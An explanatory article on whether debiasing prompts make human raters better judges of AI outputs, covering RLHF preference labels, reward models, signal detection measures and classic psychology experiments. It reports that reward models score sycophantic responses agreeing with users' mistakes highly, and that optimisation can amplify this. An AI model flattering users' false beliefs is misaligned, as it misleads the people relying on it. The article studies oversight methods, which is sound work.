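# Can structured debiasing prompts make human overseers better judges of AI outputs?

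## Human raters of AI outputs and the prompts meant to correct their biases

Companies that build AI language models pay people, called raters, to compare the models' answers, grade them and check them for mistakes. Developers use these judgments to train new models and to find out how far they can rely on existing ones. Raters also make mistakes, and some of their errors tend in the same direction from person to person. Psychologists call such a tendency a bias.

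A debiasing prompt is a short instruction or question that appears during a task and is meant to reduce a bias. It might ask the rater why a first verdict could be wrong, tell them that someone will want the verdict explained, or ask what would follow if one fact were different. Psychologists had published experiments on such prompts by 1984. Researchers have only more recently asked whether the prompts make people better judges of AI outputs, and few studies have tested this directly.

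### Two rating jobs

One job of human raters is to choose the better of two responses. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and adds that he thinks it is Sydney but isn't sure. One reply warmly agrees, and the other corrects him and names Canberra. The rater records which is better, and that record is called a preference label. Many raters answer on a five- or eight-step scale that runs from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a book chapter, explains that developers commonly reduce these answers to a simple choice between the two replies before training. The label is only relative, because the rater has to pick one reply even if both are wrong.

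AI developers currently use human raters. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card*, published for a 2026 model, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

The other job is to decide whether an AI's answer to a hard question is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave this job to 192 people recruited online. Each got four questions with two possible answers: one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine, and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The raters first guessed alone and got 55% right, barely better than chance. They then questioned OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and gave a final answer with a probability attached. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always; its own answer was correct on exactly three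 of each person's four questions. The rater in this situation knows less than the system. Work on scalable oversight starts from this problem and looks for methods that let people judge AI outputs they could not reliably judge unaided.

### How preference labels become a reward model

Developers use preference labels to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. They then use the labels to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

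The link between labels and scores is a formula. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give it in its standard form:

P(the rater prefers response 1 to response 2) = logistic(β(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses, which represent how good the rater considers each one. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameter β measures how consistently the rater's choices follow the rewards. If response 1 is better by one unit, the rater picks it 73% of the time when β is 1, 95% when β is 3, and 50% when β is 0. In training, the choices are known but the rewards are not, so the developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The slides of the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* stress that this single score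 has to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

Developers usually fix β at one value for all raters and comparisons. Horter and colleagues object that this treats every departure from the rewards as uniform random noise, when human error often isn't.

### Why mistakes that lean one way do more damage

Random mistakes are fairly harmless. Suppose attentive raters would choose the better of two responses 80% of the time, but a fifth of all labels come from people who click without reading. The better response then receives 74% of the labels. Its lead is smaller, but it still ranks first, and the noise doesn't favor any style of answer. Chance variation also shrinks as labels accumulate.

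Adding more raters does not correct a bias that most of them share. In the Linda problem, which Horter and colleagues use as their example, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who is concerned with social justice. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it cannot be more probable than the first, so asking more people makes a wrong majority more likely.

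Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how a small bias among raters affects a reward model. In their example, two responses have equal merit, so raters should split evenly. Some condition affects a fifth of the labels and raises the preference for one response by 15 percentage points in those labels, which moves the overall preference from 0.50 to 0.53. To fit the new figure, the reward model has to change the gap between the two responses' scores by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. With a hundred labels on such pairs, chance variation of about five percentage points would hide the three-point shift. With ten thousand, chance variation falls to half a point and the reward model learns the bias accurately.

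The final stage of training can enlarge the raters' bias. In the idealised case, the odds of the favoured response grow by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. At an arbitrary λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that psychological strain biases raters, but they use illustrative numbers that nobody has yet measured in real preference data. The arithmetic holds for a bias from any source. Checking raters against one another is a poor safeguard, because raters who share a bias agree.

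There is some evidence that reward models favour responses that agree with the user's mistakes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions to which the user had attached a wrong belief, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. They scored all the responses with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When they picked the top-scoring response from a growing number of candidates, agreement with the error rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The experiment measured reward models and not people, so part of the bias may come from models failing to recognise a true correction. Still, human labels are a likely source of the preferences that reward models learn from comparisons.

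Both groups propose correcting for rater bias after the labels are collected. Shapira and colleagues would subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, because they think removing human bias at its source is often infeasible. Horter and colleagues lower β for comparisons that another AI model flags as probably biased, so that those labels count for less. Debiasing prompts instead try to reduce the bias in the raters' own judgments. Their success matters most in the second job, where someone may act on the rater's verdict directly, with no later training step to correct it.

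### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Two biases come up constantly in this work. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that in settings such as aviation, automation bias leads people both to act on wrong advice from a system and to overlook problems that it fails to flag.

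An invented question in contract law helps to separate them. A seller offers a van by letter. The seller posts a withdrawal on Tuesday, and it arrives on Thursday. The buyer posts an acceptance on Wednesday. Asked whether there is a contract, the AI answers no, because the seller withdrew before the buyer accepted. That is wrong under the usual common-law rule, because a withdrawal takes effect when it arrives, while an acceptance takes effect when the buyer posts it.

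A rater who has always believed that a withdrawal takes effect when posted shows confirmation bias by approving an AI answer that fits this belief without looking up the rule. Another rater, who has no opinion about contract law but has heard that the model is usually right, shows automation bias by approving the same answer even though a textbook passage on the screen contradicts it. If the AI gave the opposite answer, the first rater would look for a flaw, while the second would still approve.

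Confirmation bias and deference to a machine can be hard to tell apart in practice. Recchia and colleagues point out that judges may assume the model is highly competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. When confirmation bias then leads them to favour evidence for that belief, the result looks just like deference. A similar ambiguity arises when raters favour a reply that endorses a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that they might do so because the reply feels kinder or because they share the mistake. Only the second is confirmation bias, and a prompt that reduces one effect may not reduce the other.

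### Three prompts for the same answer

A consider-the-opposite prompt asks the rater for reasons why their current judgment might be wrong, or why another answer might be right. If the rater is about to approve the AI's answer about the van, the prompt could read, "Before you submit, write down two reasons why there might be a contract after all." This is meant to get a rater who has only looked for support to look for the rule about when a withdrawal takes effect.

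An accountability prompt tells the rater that they will have to justify their judgment, or how they reached it, to someone else. One that focuses on the process could read, "A contract lawyer will read your verdict and ask you to explain, step by step, how you reached it." Another version could say only that the lawyer will ask the rater to defend the verdict. Neither indicates where the error might be, so the rater has to find it alone.

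A counterfactual prompt asks how the output or the verdict would change if some fact, step or assumption were different: "Suppose the seller's second letter had been lost in the post. Would the AI's reasoning still lead to the same answer? Should it?" By the AI's reasoning there would still be no contract, even though the buyer would never have heard of any withdrawal. This odd result points to the faulty assumption. But whoever wrote the prompt had to know or guess which fact to vary, and with a hard problem that may be most of the difficulty.

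All of these can also serve as cognitive forcing, a design that makes a person think or wait before seeing or accepting an AI's answer. The consider-the-opposite prompt becomes cognitive forcing if the submit button stays inactive until the rater has typed the two reasons.

### Measures that resemble debiasing prompts

A general warning tells people that a bias exists and leaves them to notice when it affects them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to enable the people who oversee those systems to be aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) shows that this duty doesn't extend to the organisations that deploy the systems, although they control many of the conditions that produce the bias. A debiasing prompt directs people to think about the answer on the screen in a specific way, which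 awareness alone doesn't make them do.

Paying raters for accuracy gives them a motive to be careful without telling them what to do. Recchia and colleagues told half their raters about a possible £6 bonus and found no significant effect on whether the final answers were correct. However, the bonus depended on whether an AI that imitated the rater's way of questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of paying people for their own right answers.

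Training courses, including the "AI literacy" lessons that Bengio and colleagues list among proposed remedies, take place before the task, so raters have to remember them at the right moment. A debiasing prompt appears with the answer they are judging.

AI-written assistance is the measure most easily confused with a debiasing prompt. Recchia and colleagues had half their raters read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer, and cited the 1984 research on considering the opposite as justification. But those raters did not have to produce any reasons themselves, and the reasons they read came from the system they were supposed to be checking. A model can argue well for a false answer, and raters may treat an objection they thought of themselves differently from one they read. Such experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence about debiasing prompts.

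### The argument for the prompts

The case for putting these prompts in front of raters needs five premises.

1. *Raters' errors come from biases that a prompt can reach.* Someone who has never met the rule about posted withdrawals may reflect for an hour and not discover it. Other errors come from the effort of correcting. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 people on an AI-assisted annotation task, who were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. An easier way to enter corrections might do more there than any question about the opposite.

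2. *The prompt changes how raters reason.* A rater can type two empty reasons and carry on as before. A rater can also take the prompt as a hint that this answer is wrong, and change the verdict without having thought any harder about contracts.

3. *The change falls mainly on wrong outputs.* When a model is right three times in four, a prompt that makes raters reject more of everything, good and bad alike, costs three right answers for every wrong one it catches. In the choice between two responses, the prompt has to reverse mistaken preferences more often than sound ones.

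4. *The prompt adds no new error of similar size.* A rater who expects to face a reviewer might choose whatever verdict is easiest to defend. In the first job, that could mean a lean towards cautious responses in place of a lean towards agreeable ones, and the reward model would learn the new lean as readily as the old.

5. *The effect survives repeated use and carries over to new tasks.* Recchia and colleagues' raters spent a median of 29 minutes on their four questions. A typical contract for preference data, by Lambert's account, might run for six weeks, with fresh batches arriving every week. A question that makes someone stop and think on the first morning may be one more box to click through by the second week, and the questions will have changed by then too.

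## How to tell better judgment from greater suspicion

A debiasing prompt can help raters catch more of an AI's mistakes and still leave them less accurate overall. Suppose raters check answers to questions with two options, so that rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one. The AI is right 75% of the time. Without a prompt, raters accept 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. With a consider-the-opposite prompt, they accept 80% and 60%. These invented rates give the following results for 400 answers:

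| | No prompt | With prompt | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 300 | 270 | 240 | 300 |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 100 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 290 (72.5%) | 280 (70%) | 300 (75%) |

Raters catch 20 more wrong answers, which doubles the share of errors they catch from 20% to 40%, but they also reject 30 more right answers. A researcher who reported only the share of errors caught would seem to have a success.

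The last column is the deference baseline, the accuracy a rater would reach by always accepting the AI's answer. Here it is higher than the raters' accuracy both with and without the prompt. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a benchmark based on the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following one's own first judgment. For Recchia and colleagues' raters, that benchmark would be the model's accuracy, 75%.

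### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a rater can tell right answers from wrong ones and how willing the rater is to accept answers, which accuracy mixes together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs. The theory assumes that right answers seem sounder to the rater on average, but that some wrong answers seem sounder than some right ones. The rater accepts any answer that seems sound enough.

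Discrimination is how far apart the impressions of right and wrong answers lie. The acceptance threshold is how sound an answer must seem before the rater accepts it. The usual measure of discrimination is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, and 16% into about −1. A rater who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, however many they accept. In the example, d′ is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44 without the prompt and 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 with it. The threshold, c, is the negative of the average of the same two z values, and a c of 0 means no lean towards accepting or rejecting. With the prompt, it rises from −1.06 to −0.55.

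The prompt slightly improved the raters' discrimination. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have accepted about 76% of right answers when rejecting 40% of wrong ones, but they accepted 80%. The prompt also raised their threshold for accepting an answer, which lowered their accuracy. With the better discrimination and the old threshold, they would have scored about 74%. The best possible threshold would have brought them only to 75.3%, and they would have had to accept 94% of the wrong answers to reach it. Someone who discriminates this weakly should overrule the AI only when an answer looks very bad.

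A small rise in d′ is not strong evidence of better judgment by itself. In the example, 40% of rejections are justified both without the prompt (20 of 50) and with it (40 of 100), which looks more like the same judgment applied twice as often. d′ still rises because its formula assumes that the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width. Researchers can rely less on that assumption by asking for graded ratings instead of a yes or no. They can then calculate the area under the curve, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one.

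The theory also describes the biases more exactly. In its terms, automation bias is too low a threshold for accepting answers from a machine. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) treats people's bias towards their own side as a lower threshold for claims that fit their views than for claims that don't. Confirmation bias in a rater can be described the same way. Not knowing the rule about posted withdrawals, by contrast, is a problem of low discrimination.

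An interface can move the threshold while accuracy stays about the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI help, some got a recommendation from a system that was right 70% of the time, and some got only tools for exploring the evidence. People who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying that the theme was there. Their threshold, c, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of the group without AI, while the group with only the exploration tools had roughly the same threshold as the group without AI. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, though with 20 puzzles per person the experiment could have missed a small difference. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold.

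### When catching more errors pays

Whether the prompt in the example helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let e be the share of its answers that are wrong. The prompt makes raters reject an extra 20% of wrong answers and an extra 10% of right ones, so

change in accuracy = 0.20e − 0.10(1 − e) = 0.30e − 0.10

If a prompt makes raters reject an extra share a of right answers and an extra share b of wrong ones, it raises accuracy only when the error rate e, the share of answers that are wrong, is above a/(a + b). For example, if b is twice a, e must be above one third.

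Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. At an error rate of 25%, the prompt catches 5 extra errors per hundred answers and throws away 7.5 extra right answers. It therefore pays only if a missed error costs more than 1.5 times as much as a wrongly rejected answer. The required ratio climbs quickly as errors become rarer:

| AI answers that are wrong | Change in accuracy | A missed error must cost more than |
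|---|---|---|
| 50% | +5 points | 0.5 wrong rejections |
| 33.3% | none | 1 |
| 25% | −2.5 points | 1.5 |
| 10% | −7 points | 4.5 |
| 5% | −8.5 points | 9.5 |
| 1% | −9.7 points | 49.5 |

A prompt that helps with a weak model can therefore do harm with a better one, even if raters respond to it in the same way. Their responses may also change. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the remaining errors become harder to detect as systems improve, because the outputs look more convincing. Raters' discrimination would then fall as the model's error rate falls.

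*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's skill at working with AI, gives a general rule for the best threshold for rejecting an answer. If missing an error and rejecting a right answer are equally bad, a rater should reject an answer only when the evidence against it is at least N times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one, where N is the odds that the AI is right. N is 3 for an AI that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. If missing an error is five times as bad as rejecting a right answer, the rater can divide N by five.

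Checking can still be worthwhile once models are good. Wrongly rejecting a drug dose may take up ten minutes of a pharmacist's time, while missing an error may kill the patient, so a ratio of 50 to 1 is easy to justify. The relevant error rate is also the rate among answers that reach the rater. A company that sends people only the doubtful cases, or moves them to harder tasks as the model improves, might keep that rate above one third for a long time. For routine labelling, where both mistakes are about equally harmful, the figures in the table are much less encouraging.

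### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers who study AI advice usually call accepting wrong answers over-reliance, and rejecting or ignoring right ones under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported over-reliance as a separate measure, but only eight reported under-reliance that way. A study that reports only over-reliance cannot show whether a prompt improved people's judgment or just made them reject more answers, including right ones.

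Simple acceptance rates have another weakness. A rater who would have given the same wrong answer alone hasn't necessarily relied on the AI at all. Most of the 22 experiments therefore asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's, which lets researchers concentrate on cases where the two disagree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures of this kind:

- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
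- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports averages from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it correctly disagreed with people, they switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. When it wrongly disagreed, they kept their own answer in 80%. If these averages are treated as acceptance rates of 34% for correct advice and 20% for wrong advice, d′ is about 0.43, close to that of the invented raters without a prompt. But people's threshold erred in the opposite direction from those raters', making them too reluctant to accept advice when the AI disagreed with them.

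More suspicion would have made these people less accurate. The AI correctly disagreed with them in 21% of all cases and wrongly in 13%. A prompt that made them ten percentage points more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but ten points less likely to accept its advice when it was right, would have gained 1.3 correct answers per hundred cases and lost 2.1. The case against suspicion was clearest in a dataset on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Berger and colleagues calculate that taking more of the advice would have made people considerably more accurate there. Designing a prompt on the assumption that every group of raters trusts AI too much would be a mistake.

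When people follow the AI may matter more than how often they do. Guo and colleagues split the accuracy that people lose into two parts by comparing them with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI as often as they did, but in the cases where doing so is most likely to help. The gap between this decision-maker's accuracy and the best achievable accuracy is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest of the participants' loss comes from choosing the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment that used questions from the American law school admission test, in which the original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their accuracy very little. Most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases, which a general increase in suspicion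 would not fix.

### Calibration

Raters often give a probability that their verdict is correct. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the raters are right. For example, when a well-calibrated rater gives verdicts with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Calibration matters because someone may use the raters' confidence to decide which verdicts need a second check.

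The Brier score is a common way to score probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a verdict is right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. If a rater gives ten verdicts with 90% confidence and gets seven right, the score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.25, the same as if the rater had said 50% every time. With 70% confidence, the same verdicts would have scored 0.21. A prompt can therefore improve the score without changing any verdicts, by making an overconfident rater less confident.

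However, good calibration does not require discrimination. If an AI is right 75% of the time, a rater who gives each of its answers a 75% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That rater's Brier score is about 0.19, which serves as a deference baseline for probabilities. To beat it, a rater has to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones.

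### Preference labels often have no right answer

All of these measures require someone to know which outputs are right, which is possible for some preference labels. If a user says that Sydney is Australia's capital, for example, a reply that corrects this to Canberra is better than one that agrees, and researchers can count how often raters choose it. Choosing between two replies also involves no acceptance threshold, so raters can't score better just by being more suspicious of both. They may still favour the reply they read first, so researchers have to vary the order.

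There may be no fact about which of two drafts of a condolence letter is better. In such cases, researchers often measure agreement between raters instead of accuracy, which can be misleading. Suppose two raters each pick the better reply 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 58% of pairs. If a prompt leads both to always pick the longer reply, and that reply is better 60% of the time, their agreement rises to 100% but their accuracy falls to 60%.

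Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe a further problem with making raters choose. A rater who finds two options equally reasonable still has to pick one, so the label reflects both what they think and how they break ties. The study examined how developers select AI systems to replace human raters by comparing the systems' ratings with people's. When five commercial models rated text for toxicity, the usual comparison selected a system that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. The study didn't use debiasing prompts, but the same problem could easily affect a test of one. A prompt that changed only how raters break ties would change the labels, and the reward model trained on them, without improving the raters' judgment of the replies.

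One way around this is to let raters mark both replies as acceptable. Another is to plant errors, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest for studies of how far people rely on language models. Researchers insert a mistake into a good reply and see whether raters still prefer it. Getting the model itself to produce the errors can be difficult. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a model that refused when told to state a falsehood about the test materials and sometimes explained why, which revealed the trick. The test designers had to insert the errors by program after the model had replied. Planted errors also show only whether raters notice that kind of error, so they reveal little about whether a prompt makes people better at judging tone or tact.

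### What a fair test has to report

Misinformation research has already faced much of this problem. In the online game Bad News, which more than a million people have played, players spread fake news to learn how it works. Several studies found that players trusted false headlines less afterwards. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report in *Re-examining the bad news game* that two of them re-analysed the data with signal detection methods. In all but two cases, the game had made people more suspicious of headlines in general without improving their ability to tell true ones from false ones.

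One of the exceptions was a study of 1,002 people in India, but all of them saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants, swapping the two sets for about half of them and committing to their main analysis in advance. They found no improvement in discrimination. A test of a debiasing prompt needs the same precautions, so that differences between the sets of questions aren't mistaken for changes in the raters' judgment.

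It also has to report the share of wrong answers in the test and the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately. If half the answers in the opening example had been wrong, the same prompt would have raised accuracy from 55% to 60%, and a company whose model errs 5% of the time could not tell from that result that the prompt might lower its reviewers' accuracy. Readers who have both rates can redo the calculation for their own model's error rate and for how much each kind of mistake matters to them. Even then, the rates may not be exactly the same, because people can judge answers differently when the share of wrong ones changes. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence that the game raised trust in true items when true and false ones were equally common, but not when most were false.

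A study should randomly assign raters to get the prompt or no prompt, then compare both groups' results with the deference baseline and the accuracy of raters working alone. A third group could write a two-sentence summary of each answer, which takes about as long as giving two objections. If this group improved as much as the prompted group, the benefit probably came from slowing down rather than from considering the opposite. Because of confirmation bias, the study should also report separate results for AI answers that match the rater's first guess and those that contradict it.

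Finally, a test needs enough wrong answers to measure how often each rater accepts them. Recchia and colleagues' raters each saw only one, so each rater's acceptance rate was either 0% or 100%, and z is infinite for both. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of wrong answers accepted and 1 to the total number of wrong answers, which turns these rates into 25% and 75%. Longer tests have the same problem if the model is rarely wrong. At an error rate of 5%, a rater who checks 200 answers sees about ten wrong ones, and chance alone moves the share they accept by about 15 percentage points. A fall from 80% to 60% would be hard to detect in one person. Researchers can pool many raters or include more wrong answers than raters would normally see. If they add wrong answers, they have to recalculate accuracy for a realistic error rate.

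## Asking raters to consider the opposite

The consider-the-opposite prompt comes from research on how people judge social questions. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several biases arise from the same failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They credit Francis Bacon with noticing this first. On this account, even honest and diligent people can be biased because contrary evidence doesn't come to mind, so asking them for it should help more than asking them to be fair.

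They tested this in two experiments. One examined how people take in new evidence on a social issue, where they tend to accept a study that supports their view and look for flaws in one that doesn't. The other examined how people check a first impression of someone's personality. A typical mistake is to ask questions that can only confirm the impression. For example, someone who suspects that a new colleague is outgoing might ask what she enjoys about parties, which even a shy person could answer.

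Lord and colleagues prompted people to consider the opposite, either by explicitly telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told other participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did.

An appeal to fairness makes it plainer what the experimenters want, so it should have worked better if participants had only been trying to please them. The result is good evidence that a specific request can change how people reason when a general one doesn't. However, a disputed social issue has no answer key, so a reduction in bias there is weak evidence of how often a rater's verdicts would be correct.

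### Reasons against one's own answer

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) had already tested a similar request on questions with known answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way and gave a probability that each answer was right. Before answering another ten, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option.

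Without the reasons, people were right 62.9% of the time but gave their answers an average probability of 72.0%, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With the reasons, they were right 66.9% of the time and gave an average probability of 69.7%, which cut their overconfidence to 2.8 points. Their Brier score improved from 0.246, about what someone would get by always saying 50%, to 0.209. Calibration clearly improved, but the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant.

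Listing every reason took about three minutes per question, which is a lot for someone with hundreds of answers to check. The second experiment used a version closer to a practical prompt. Two hundred people chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then gave a probability. One group wrote a reason that supported their answer, another wrote a reason that contradicted it, and the third wrote one of each. The table compares each group's results with its own on ordinary questions. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the share of answers that were right.

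| Reason requested | Overconfidence, without and with reasons | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| Contradicting | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Calibration improved significantly only for people who wrote reasons against their own answers. Writing supporting reasons had almost no effect, presumably because people think of those anyway. Both groups had to stop and write something, which suggests that extra effort alone doesn't improve calibration.

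Koriat and colleagues had expected that writing one supporting and one contradicting reason would help too, and they say they don't fully understand why it didn't. Calibration error fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote one of each and in the group that wrote only contradicting reasons, although the change was not significant in the first group. The two groups may therefore differ less than the significance tests suggest. Koriat and colleagues tentatively suggest that writing even one supporting reason may be enough to set off the bias, unless people look for every contrary reason, as they did in the first experiment. When people wrote one of each, the contradicting reason was seldom independent of the supporting one and sometimes just qualified it.

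People also found it hard to give contradicting reasons. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group from the main analysis because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons. The improvement remained significant when those people were included. The questions tested general knowledge, and people got nearly two thirds of them right, so they usually knew something relevant.

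A bigger problem for using the prompt on raters is that people in the first experiment seemed to ignore how strong their objections were when deciding how confident to be. They had scored the strength of every reason they wrote, and their confidence in an answer correlated at 0.66 with the strength of their first reason for choosing it, but at about zero with the strength of their reasons against it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write contrary reasons lowered confidence overall, but that people still based their confidence in each answer on the supporting reasons.

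That looks more like general suspicion than better discrimination. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones a little better after people listed reasons, but the difference was not significant. A general fall in confidence is still an improvement for overconfident people, but it won't help a company decide which of a rater's verdicts to check again.

### A push in the direction the prompt names

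Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. An AI's answer could anchor a rater who has to judge a quantity, such as a price or a dose. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, explain anchoring much as Lord and colleagues explain other biases. Someone who hears that a car might be worth 5,000 Marks tests the idea by recalling facts that fit it. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when the person makes an estimate.

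To test a remedy, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He told half of them that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 Marks, and the other half about 5,000. Some then estimated the car's value. He told the rest that a friend thought his figure was too high (or too low), and asked them for reasons against the figure before they gave their estimates.

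When the experts were not asked that question, those who had heard the high figure valued the car at 3,563 Marks on average, and those who had heard the low one valued it at 2,520. When they were asked it, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, so the gap fell by two thirds, from 1,043 Marks to 347. Mussweiler and colleagues cite earlier research in which neither a prize for accuracy nor a warning that named the direction of the bias reduced anchoring. They also cite an experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which people eliminated the effect by listing one reason against what the anchor implied.

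The friend's comment makes the result harder to interpret. Mechanics may have been reluctant to contradict a customer's high figure, and the friend's opinion could have made it easier to disagree. Mussweiler and colleagues reply that politeness can't explain why the question also raised the estimates of experts who had heard the low figure, since a higher valuation would be unlikely to offend the owner. But the friend also told the experts whether the figure was too high or too low, and some of them may have adjusted their estimates for that reason alone.

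The second study didn't involve a friend or a customer. The experimenters gave 31 students a figure of 20% or 80%, supposedly chosen at random, and asked whether the German chancellor Helmut Kohl's chance of winning the next election was higher or lower than that figure. They asked a similar question about the opposition leader Oskar Lafontaine's chance of being nominated. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, others listed three arguments that it wouldn't, and others listed none. Finally, all the students gave their own estimates.

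Listing arguments for the event raised the estimates by about half a standard deviation, and listing arguments against it lowered them by about the same amount, whether the anchor was high or low. Students who had seen the high anchor of 80% and then argued that Kohl would win gave the highest estimates. Listing arguments therefore moved the estimates in whichever direction the experimenters had asked for, which reduced the error only if they had picked the right direction.

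In the experiment that Mussweiler and colleagues ran in garages, the experimenters knew which figure people should argue against because they had set the misleading figures themselves. A developer who writes a prompt for raters doesn't know which of the AI's answers are wrong. Asking raters for two reasons why an answer might be wrong pushes them towards rejecting every answer, including the three in four that are right when the AI is 75% accurate. Mussweiler and colleagues say in a note that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment when people wrongly believe it is biased.

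The experts in the garage experiment also thought of more arguments against the high figure (2.67 on average) than against the low one (1.33), which was much closer to what they thought the car was worth. If raters can also think of more arguments against wrong answers than right ones, the prompt could help them tell the two apart as well as making them more suspicious. Raters may find this harder, though, because the experts had years of experience and had the car in front of them.

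### Averaging two estimates from one person

A question with many possible answers has no single opposite. Hirt and Markman proposed in 1995 that people could consider any plausible alternative instead. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig asked students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, and then to estimate each date again. For the second estimate, they prompted half the students to assume that the first was wrong, think of a few reasons why, decide for themselves whether it was too high or too low, and give an alternative.

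Herzog and Hertwig then averaged each student's two estimates. Suppose an event happened in 1750 and someone guesses 1790 and then 1720. The guesses are wrong by 40 and 30 years, but their average, 1755, is wrong by only five. Averaging helps most when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. The students' estimates did so for 13.6% of the questions with the prompt and 7.9% without it.

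Averaging a prompted student's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for students who estimated twice without the prompt. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's reduced it by 7.1%. The prompted second estimates were not reliably more accurate than the first ones, so the benefit depended on averaging the two. For about a quarter of the prompted students, the average was less accurate than the first estimate.

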